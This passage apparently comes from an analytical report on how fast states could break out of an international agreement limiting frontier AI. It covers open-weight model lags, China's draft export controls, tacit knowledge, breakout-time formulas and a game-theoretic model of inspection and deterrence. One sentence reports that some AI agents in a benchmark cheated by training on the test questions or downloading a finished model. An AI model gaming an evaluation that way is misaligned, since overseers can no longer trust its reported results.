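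It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Measured on release day, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a closed laboratory makes a breakthrough and narrowing as others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. Three eras are little evidence of how long the next breakthrough will stay exclusive.

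For calculations, four months is a reasonable lag for general ability and seven to ten for long or unfamiliar tasks.

### What the weights leave out

Weights are the end product of training. Someone who has them can run the model and train it further, but can't work out from them how to repeat the original training run. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open models, says developers seldom share their training data or code. Mozilla checked 16 well-known open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and none included the information about training data that the definition requires.

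A state that downloads the weights still needs chips to run them, and if it skipped training, it might have only a few machines. Sixteen H100s could run only about 100 copies of Ergo, under the same assumptions about chip speed and efficiency as the earlier estimate of 17,000 copies. That might be enough for a small team of hackers, but not for automating a country's research.

The weights also don't show how to make a better model, though they can greatly reduce the compute needed to make one. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024 after a training run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scores 133 on Epoch AI's index. The company then used V3 as the starting point for its reasoning models. The May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, with a total of 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V3.2 from December 2025 scores 146, with 4.2 × 10²⁴. Extra training that used about a quarter as much compute as the original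 run added 13 points, well over the 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

Anyone could have downloaded V3 and tried the same thing. DeepSeek succeeded because it had the data and knew how to train a model to reason. The gain may also be unusually large, because reasoning was a new technique and a model can learn it only once.

### If the leading developers stop

If the leading companies stopped advancing but developers everywhere could still release models up to the agreed level, open models would probably catch up with the old frontier within four to ten months. This would not breach the agreement, but it would give every state a free copy of a model at the limit, from which it could begin a breakout. Open models would then improve more slowly, since their developers would no longer have better models to imitate.

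If the companies also stopped releasing weights on the day the agreement started, the best open model would stay 31 points below the leader, by Raschka's figures for December 2026. A state without a frontier company of its own would keep that handicap, which would otherwise disappear within months. The handicap isn't large, however. DeepSeek's progress after V3 suggests that a skilled team could make up a gap of a few months with modest compute. A ban on releases therefore helps most if it starts early, before the models worth withholding are public. Plan A, the proposed five-year pause, advises against releasing frontier weights.

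Neither the United States nor China has such a ban. Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and published its full weights on the 27th. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed companies to release such a capable model, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Also in July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

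### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would ban 14 outright and require approval for the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

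The restricted group is broader. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, explains that a large model's core technology would need approval if the model meets any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The compute condition would matter little at first. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's rough estimate, less than a sixth of the threshold. Several of the best Chinese models meet at least one of the other two conditions. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

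The draft then exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, which removes most of these models from the controls. Rong concludes that V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would face no real restriction, but that ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are secret, would be restricted. The exemption reflects the fact that released weights can't be recalled, so requiring a licence for a file that foreigners already have would achieve nothing.

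China could still control future model releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a new release would need some form of permission. The consultation closed on 15 November, and companies already have to register certain technology transfers while the final rules are pending. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Officials could use the same procedure to refuse other companies.

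The draft isn't meant to slow AI down. The ministry wants most AI technology to remain freely exportable, and the controls wouldn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. But Mozilla reports that in August 2026, seven of the eight most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, came from China. If Beijing stopped approving new releases, it could cut off most of the supply of new open models without a treaty.

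### Published recipes

Developers publish far more about their methods than about their data. The technical reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were detailed enough for Barnett to identify the 36 innovations in the study of research compute. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that went further, releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model it trained on public supercomputers. A state that wants to learn how to run a large training project can study that one from beginning to end.

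A company's secret methods don't stay secret for long. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same level 130 days later, and DeepSeek published its method. Cloutier and colleagues consider such reverse engineering normal and say that imitating the leader's outputs speeds it up.

Epoch AI's data show how evenly the knowledge had spread among Chinese companies by late 2025.

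| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |

Within five months, four companies reached almost the same capability with almost the same amount of compute. If the skill depended on secrets that only one team knew, their scores should differ more. Half a year later, Meituan, a company better known for food delivery, trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

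However, these companies all recruit from the same pool of experienced engineers, and a state without such a pool may do worse. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-40B, which took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scored 103.5. Four months later Alibaba's Qwen-14B scored 112.4 with nearly the same compute. Some of the difference reflects four months of general progress and perhaps better data, but the Emirates had the money and the chips and still produced a weaker model.

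Even using a finished model takes some skill. Of the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 23% named deploying and hosting open models as a challenge, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

### Agents that train models

AI agents could supply some of the missing expertise. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a small pre-trained model, one benchmark, a single H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score as far as possible. The agent had to find a strategy, collect data from the web, write the training code and run the experiments by itself.

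The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, while the finished versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Agents did better on narrow goals. One running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one.

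The agents were at a disadvantage in this comparison because the companies had whole teams and much more than ten hours on one chip. But they also had an easier task, since each agent had to improve only one score, while a company has to make its model good at many tasks. The result shows at least that by March 2026 an agent could do the whole job without help, though not yet well.

Agents can also improve methods that already work. In the same month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let one spend about two days tuning the training code of a small language model. He had already tuned the code by hand, but the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

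These agents date from early 2026. METR later estimated that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that agents now do much more in a laboratory with plenty of chips and experts to direct them. Nobody has published a test in which agents run a frontier-sized training project for a team of beginners, which is the case that matters most for a state with little experience.

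Such a state also doesn't need to rent its agents from a foreign company. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the best result in *PostTrainBench*, and newer open models score higher. In at least one field, open models have already replaced rare and expensive experts. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 took published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. If open models become equally good at training other models, states will be able to download much of the skill along with the weights.

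### Knowledge that people learn by doing

The opposing argument is that the most important knowledge never gets written down. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice and from working with others who already have it, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement built up over years. Computer programs could simulate an explosion only approximately, so a designer had to know when to distrust the result.

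MacKenzie and Spinardi also found evidence in the history of the first bomb programs. The Manhattan Project took less than three years from its start under the US Army in 1942 to the first test in 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from its spies, yet needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project and still took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb. If written information were enough, both countries should have been faster than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired, the world might partly lose the ability, and a later government would have to reinvent the bomb rather than just look up how to make it.

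This would help a renunciation of AI last, because unused skill fades, whereas every other trend covered so far makes a breakout easier over time. After ten years without frontier training, many of the people who had run large clusters would have left the field.

The Soviet and British delays don't measure the difficulty of design alone, because both countries spent much of that time building reactors and plants to produce plutonium. In an American experiment that began in 1964, three young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets designed an implosion bomb in less than three years, and experts judged that it would probably have worked. But they didn't build the bomb, which would have required many more practical skills.

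People can also practise AI development faster than weapons design. Nuclear designers had few chances to test their work, and each test was a major operation. Someone who trains small models gets a result within hours and can try again the same day. A treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave much of this practice legal, and engineers would still run existing models in large data centres.

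Tacit knowledge should matter most in the largest runs, where practice is expensive. A method that works on eight chips may fail on ten thousand, and hardware faults that are rare on one machine occur daily in a large cluster. The results from *PostTrainBench* also fit the argument, since agents with access to the published literature still fell far short of experienced teams, though some of the gap came from having so little time and compute.

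The evidence from companies is harder to reconcile with the idea that training models requires many years of apprenticeship. If it did, DeepSeek could not have matched OpenAI's new kind of model in 130 days, and four Chinese companies would be unlikely to have ended up within two points of one another. But all of these companies already had experienced teams, so their speed shows that experts can learn from other experts at a distance, but doesn't show whether beginners can.

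The need for tacit knowledge would do little to slow the United States or China if either resumed frontier AI development in the first few years of an agreement, because their experts would still be there and remember how to do the work. A state without such experts could run a released model at once, but would probably need many months of practice before it could improve on it at scale. Over a decade, the loss of skill might slow even the United States and China, unless the AI agents they kept using had learned to do the work by then.

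## Calculating how breakout time shrinks

A state that knows how to train a frontier model still has to do the computation. The time this takes depends on how many FLOP the renounced capability requires and how fast the state's chips can perform them. Both change even while the state honours the agreement, so its breakout time can fall from months to days.

### From FLOP to days

Dividing the work by the speed gives the training time:

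training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip)

A chip's useful speed is lower than its top speed, because chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for each other.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose training a model with the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A hypothetical state has 10,000 H100-equivalents, and each performs 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s. Together they perform 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so training takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

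MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* implies the same speed per chip, since it gives 730 days as the time 16 H100s would need for 10²⁴ FLOP. That speed is close to an H100's maximum. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, the example run would take 289 days, and all the training times below would be 2.5 times as long, but they would shrink at the same rate.

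Each year the FLOP needed fall by a factor g, and the state's stock of chips grows by a factor h. After t years the training time is

T(t) = (F₀ ÷ gᵗ) ÷ (N₀ × hᵗ × s) = T₀ ÷ (g × h)ᵗ

where F₀ is the FLOP needed at the start, N₀ the number of chips at the start, s the useful speed of each chip, and T₀ the original 116 days. The two factors multiply because a state with half the work and twice the chips finishes in a quarter of the time.

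| Combined factor (g × h) | One way it could arise | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Methods stop improving, chip stock grows 1.3× a year | 89 days | 68 days |
| 1.9 | Chip stock frozen, methods improve at the slow rate for constant compute | 61 days | 32 days |
| 3 | Chip stock frozen, methods improve 3× a year | 39 days | 13 days |
| 10 | Chip stock frozen, catch-up progress at its central estimate | 12 days | 1.2 days |

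An agreement that caps training, leaves research legal and freezes the chip stock probably belongs near the row for 3. If the stock instead grew 2.5× a year, as fast as recent chip sales, the combined factor would be 7.5, and after two years training would take two days.

The shortest times aren't literal predictions. A training run has many steps that must happen in order, so adding chips eventually stops making it faster. A result of about a day means that training is no longer the main obstacle.

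A state can also use the gain to hide its work by running fewer chips. If the FLOP needed fall tenfold a year, then after two years 100 H100-equivalents could do in 116 days what 10,000 did in the same time before. After 2.8 years, 16 would be enough. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. With chips two years newer, the group of 100 would draw about 40 kilowatts, as much as some 30 American homes, compared with about 10 megawatts for the original 10,000.

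Gan reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 during a two-year pause. The fall is slower than in most rows of the table, partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

### How long it takes to regain a lost chip stock

A state could lengthen its breakout time by destroying chips. If it keeps a fraction k of them, training takes 1 ÷ k times as long. That time then shrinks at the yearly rate c = g × h and returns to its old level when

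cᵗ = 1 ÷ k, so t = log(1 ÷ k) ÷ log c

In the example, scrapping 90% of the chips leaves 1,000 and raises the training time from 116 days to 1,157, a little over three years.

| Combined factor | Years to regain the old training time after scrapping 50% | After scrapping 90% | After scrapping 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

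Each tenfold cut in the number of chips adds the same number of years of delay but removes fewer chips than the one before. Cutting from 10,000 chips to 1,000 means destroying 9,000, and the next cut, to 100, means destroying 900.

The calculation assumes that the state can't buy replacements for the chips it scraps. At 2025 prices, 9,000 H100s cost roughly $280 million, which many governments could afford. Scrapping chips therefore lengthens breakout time only if the agreement also limits new purchases.

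Even on the first day, the state that scrapped 90% of its chips might need much less than 1,157 days. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, showed that a developer facing a very long run should often wait for better chips and methods before starting. Waiting another day is worthwhile if it shortens the run by more than a day, which is the case as long as the run would take more than

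1 ÷ ln c years

This limit is 3.8 years at a combined factor of 1.3, about 11 months at 3, and about 5 months at 10. At a factor of 10, a state with 1,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting ten months and then training for five. That would take less than 16 months in total, compared with 38 if it started at once. It could keep to the agreement while it waited, so inspectors would have only the last five months to catch it training. The state with 10,000 chips gains nothing by waiting, because its 116-day run is already below the limit in every row.

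Sevilla and colleagues estimated that a training run should last at most 14 to 15 months, based on measured progress in image recognition. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation, assuming that methods improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35× a year, and got 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. Both calculations assume that progress continues while the developer waits. A state benefits from that progress only if others keep publishing better methods or it can find them itself.

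### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out preparation time, so it underestimates breakout time. Unlike training, preparation doesn't automatically speed up when methods improve. If it always takes 60 days, breakout time starts at 176 days. After two years, breakout time falls to 73 days at a combined factor of 3 and 61 days at a factor of 10. At a factor of 10, training is then a hundred times faster, but the whole breakout is only about three times faster.

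But a state can do some of this work in advance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers who are confident an agreement won't be renewed could prepare before it expires. A state planning a secret breakout could also write software and collect data early, which would bring its breakout time closer to the formula's result.

Failed runs also make the actual time longer. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers could train on 128 machines for only one or two days at a time because faults kept needing manual repair. Bugs can also force a developer to discard a half-finished run.

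Experiments could add much more time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the final run made up a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments also use chips less efficiently, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs. If a state's experiments needed four times as many FLOP as the final run, the 116 days would become 579.

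A follower can skip many experiments by copying methods that already work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Experiments should therefore add less time if the state is rebuilding a capability others have already reached than if it is trying to go further.

Part of g comes from better training data. A state without that data gets only some of the gain, so using the full value of g underestimates its breakout time.

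Post-training can make the calculated breakout time too short or too long. If F₀ counts only pre-training, the calculated time is too short. But a state may be allowed to do some post-training before it breaks the agreement, and any capability it gains this way leaves less to do in a breakout. According to MIRI, the draft treaty would let people post-train existing models with up to 10²³ FLOP, which the 10,000 chips in the example could perform in less than three hours.

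A state that starts from a released model may need much less time than the formula suggests. If the example state could reach the renounced capability by using a quarter of the FLOP to train an open-weight model further, roughly the share that DeepSeek added to V3, it would need 29 days instead of 116.

The formula also leaves out the hardware for running the model. Hardware for a single copy adds almost nothing to the breakout time, but a state that needs thousands of copies may take longer than the formula predicts.

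Finally, a secret run may have to be slower than an open one. Scher and Thiergart consider a run spread over 20 data centres that costs 30% more than a run in one place. If the run took 30% longer instead, the 116 days would become 150.

Whether the formula gives too long or too short a time depends on the state and the date. At the start, an experienced developer with a good open-weight model might need less than 116 days, while a beginner would probably need much longer. After a few years of fast progress, the formula gives too short a time for almost everyone who still has to train a model, because training takes days but preparation and repairs still take weeks. The whole breakout would keep shrinking at the calculated rate only if AI agents sped up those tasks too.

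### Why the rate matters more than the chip count

An error in the number of chips changes the estimated breakout time by the same factor at every date, while an error in g compounds every year. If inspectors count 10,000 chips and the state has 12,000, training takes 96 days instead of 116. Two years later, it still takes five-sixths as long as the inspectors expect.

The next table takes a plausible low and high value for each input and divides the longest resulting training time by the shortest.

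| Input | Low and high value | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 8,000 and 12,000 | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Useful FLOP/s per chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| FLOP needed at the start | 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Yearly growth of the chip stock (h) | 1 and 2.5 | none | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed (g) | 2 and 50 | none | 25× | 625× |

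If the chip stock stays frozen for two years, training time falls to 29 days at a g of 2 and to 67 minutes at a g of 50. These values of g are the ends of Ho's 80% interval for catch-up progress. The pre-training studies that Ho collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* give an even wider range with error bars included, from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

Even if the range for g were much narrower, it would still add more uncertainty to training time than the hardware trend does. To estimate the longest sensible training run, Epoch AI used intervals of 2× to 6× a year for improvement in methods and 1.25× to 1.47× a year for growth in the computing power a dollar buys. After two years, training time differs ninefold between the ends of the first interval and 1.4-fold between the ends of the second.

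On the day of signing, breakout time depends heavily on the chip count and not at all on g. If g could be anywhere from 2 to 50, uncertainty about g matters more than a twofold error in the chip count after less than three months. If g lies between 2 and 6, this takes almost eight months.

After two years, the difference between a g of 2× and 10× a year changes the training time 25-fold. To be wrong by as much, inspectors would have to count 10,000 chips when the state has 250,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the inspectors would have missed more than 1% of it. This is possible, given how many chips have no known owner. Finding large undeclared stocks would therefore help inspectors much more than counting declared chips to the nearest percent.

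The number of FLOP needed at the start can also be very uncertain. If a model with the renounced capability already exists, its training compute gives a reasonable upper limit, but otherwise there is little evidence on which to base an estimate. A tenfold error in this number shifts the whole schedule by the times in the 90% column of the scrapping table. For example, at a combined factor of 3, a state that needed 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ could train the model in 116 days only about two years after the agreement began.

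Multiplying g by h also treats the two as independent, which they may not be. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a worldwide freeze on chips would slow g as well. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table of efficiency gains, methods would improve only 3.3-fold in the first two years of a freeze, instead of 12-fold. After those two years, the example state would need 35 days instead of 9 to train its model. Freezing only one state's chips would slow g much less, because that state could keep adopting methods that others discover.

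## When a shorter response window ends cooperation

A shrinking breakout time doesn't have to end an agreement. The parties can inspect more and react faster, as long as each still finds the agreement worthwhile. Gan models when it stops being worthwhile. In the model, a leader and a follower pause frontier AI development for 36 months. Both keep running existing models, studying safety and adding chips, but neither makes its AI more capable, so the gap between them appears constant. But a follower that starts a secret programme in the second year has more chips than it had in the first, so it catches up with the leader faster. In Gan's main example, the burden of deterring such a programme exceeds what either country gains from the agreement once the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

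### How the follower catches up

The pause begins when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each country's compute quadruples every year, but quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed, so the speed at which a country could do research doubles with each year of the pause.

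The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means adopting knowledge that the leader already has. In the simplest version of the model, its monthly progress is

a + δ × G

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap to the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stands still, the follower's own research closes the same amount every month, but diffusion closes less and less because less remains to copy. The follower catches up after

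T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months, where u = δ × G₀ ÷ a

G₀ is the gap at the start, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment.

Gan took the starting figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9, so diffusion accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress. The full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives 81%.

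The formula also shows why a follower that breaks out later catches up faster. After 12 months of pause, the follower's own research is twice as fast, which halves u and cuts the catch-up time to 8.2 months. After 24 months of pause, the catch-up time is 5.1 months. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. Compute grows 16-fold over those two years but catch-up time only halves, partly because diffusion doesn't speed up with more chips.

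### The payoffs

Whether the follower cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to full strategic control. If both countries pause or both race, they share control equally, while a country that breaks out successfully gets all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Gan subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

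| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and the other keeps waiting | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by cooperating.

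If inspections reveal a breakout in time, the other country can restart its own programme, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible only if restarting is better for the cheated country than waiting. It is here, because that country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

### The price of deterrence

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make while a breakout is under way. The chance that they discover it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Cheating doesn't pay if

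m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

The temptation ξ compares a country's gain from cheating with its gain from cooperating, both measured relative to racing. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, and at that minimum inspectors have a 32% chance of discovering the breakout in time. A 32% chance is enough because a country caught cheating loses so much.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is supportable, meaning that both countries can do better by signing and complying, only if the m they need is no higher than this limit. The shortest window that allows this is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

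| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The follower's response window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the inspection required would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing.

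Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than reliably stopping one. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for even at the start. The agreement therefore depends on both governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. A leader who overrated the chance of success or cared less about catastrophe might still cheat.

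### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never |
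| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps most. The 31.8-month date only marks where the model stops applying, because so little of the pause is left by then that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. Doubling the monitoring cost raises the shortest workable window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the window on the first day.

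The main example assumes the leader can restart the moment it learns of a breakout. Any delay shortens the window directly, and a delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the start. Governments may well need that long. The essay *AI breakout time*, which proposes designing a pause around this measure, argues for keeping breakout at least a year away so that "somewhat sluggish human institutions" can react.

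More chips also help a follower more when it relies less on copying. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and gains nothing through diffusion catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with such a follower could begin, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months.

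If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Whether cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to leave the other country unable to recover. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation can never be sustained, but if it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

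The division of control determines who has most to gain from cheating. A follower that expects to lose a race gains less from sharing control under an agreement, so a breakout is more attractive to it. Cooperation ends at month 2.9 if the leader would get 60% of the control in a race, and at month 25.7 if it would get 45%.

Safety research affects cooperation by changing the payoffs. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. When Gan simulates a pause in which the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the risk of catastrophe over 36 months falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. Cutting the assumed 10% risk in the payoff table by the same proportion raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections, so a response window of 5.44 months is enough to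 sustain cooperation. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

### How much the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the argument and states that there is no evidence for setting the values of survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance but ranks them only by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Without real prices, nobody can tell whether the monitoring cost in the main example is too low or too high. Halving it makes the agreement last almost to the end, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

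The inputs for catch-up time are also rough. AI Futures Project produced its proposals in about a week and called them tentative. Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, and Gan's 81% is only the share that makes a six-month lead consistent with a 12-month catch-up. If the share were 61% with the same lead, the follower would catch up in 9.1 months and cooperation would end at month 8. By contrast, doubling the length of the leader's full-speed development to 36 months moves the end of cooperation only to month 19.1.

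The risks in the game are also much lower than those in the scenario behind it, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3%. With an 80% risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting. After allowing for the chance of catastrophe, its half of the control would be worth only 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 it would spend on development. The follower would know this, so inspections would not deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart development becomes believable. Cooperation can then be sustained until month 10.4.

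Lowering the risk of full-speed development doesn't prolong cooperation either. When Gan reduces it from 75% to 25%, the leader would be willing from the first day to restart development in response to a breakout, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately, at month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost extends it only to month 5.3. In the model, a long agreement therefore holds only in a middle range of risk, where a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but not so dangerous that nobody would respond to a breakout.

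Another weakness is the assumption that the follower wins control by overtaking the leader. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits for the full 36 months, the follower passes it after a year. The follower then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage. If control goes to whoever reaches the final milestone first, the follower in this example has little reason to cheat, and its shrinking window matters much less.

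The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Cooperation still ends at month 18.9 if the leader's breakout is decisive only when it reaches the final milestone.

Monitoring would probably also get more expensive during the pause, because a breakout that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they can't fully rule out a hidden one. Gan's model keeps the price of a finding constant. If that price rose as the window shrank, cooperation would end sooner than the model predicts.

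Other omissions could move the date either way. The model leaves out false alarms by inspectors and the risk that inspections expose military or commercial secrets, both of which would make real agreements harder. But it also covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating. Even when cooperation can be sustained, the countries may still race if each expects the other to cheat.

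These weaknesses affect the date when cooperation ends much more than the direction of the trend. As long as research capacity grows and the frontier stays fixed, the later a breakout starts, the less time it takes and the more monitoring is needed to deter it. Gan proves this without assuming particular payoffs.

### Freezing chips, and improving methods in secret

If an agreement froze the chip stock and nobody improved their methods, the follower's window would stop shrinking. It would also be longer in Gan's equations, about 15 months instead of 12, because the follower's compute would no longer grow during the breakout. At the baseline payoffs and monitoring cost, cooperation could then be sustained as long as the freeze held.

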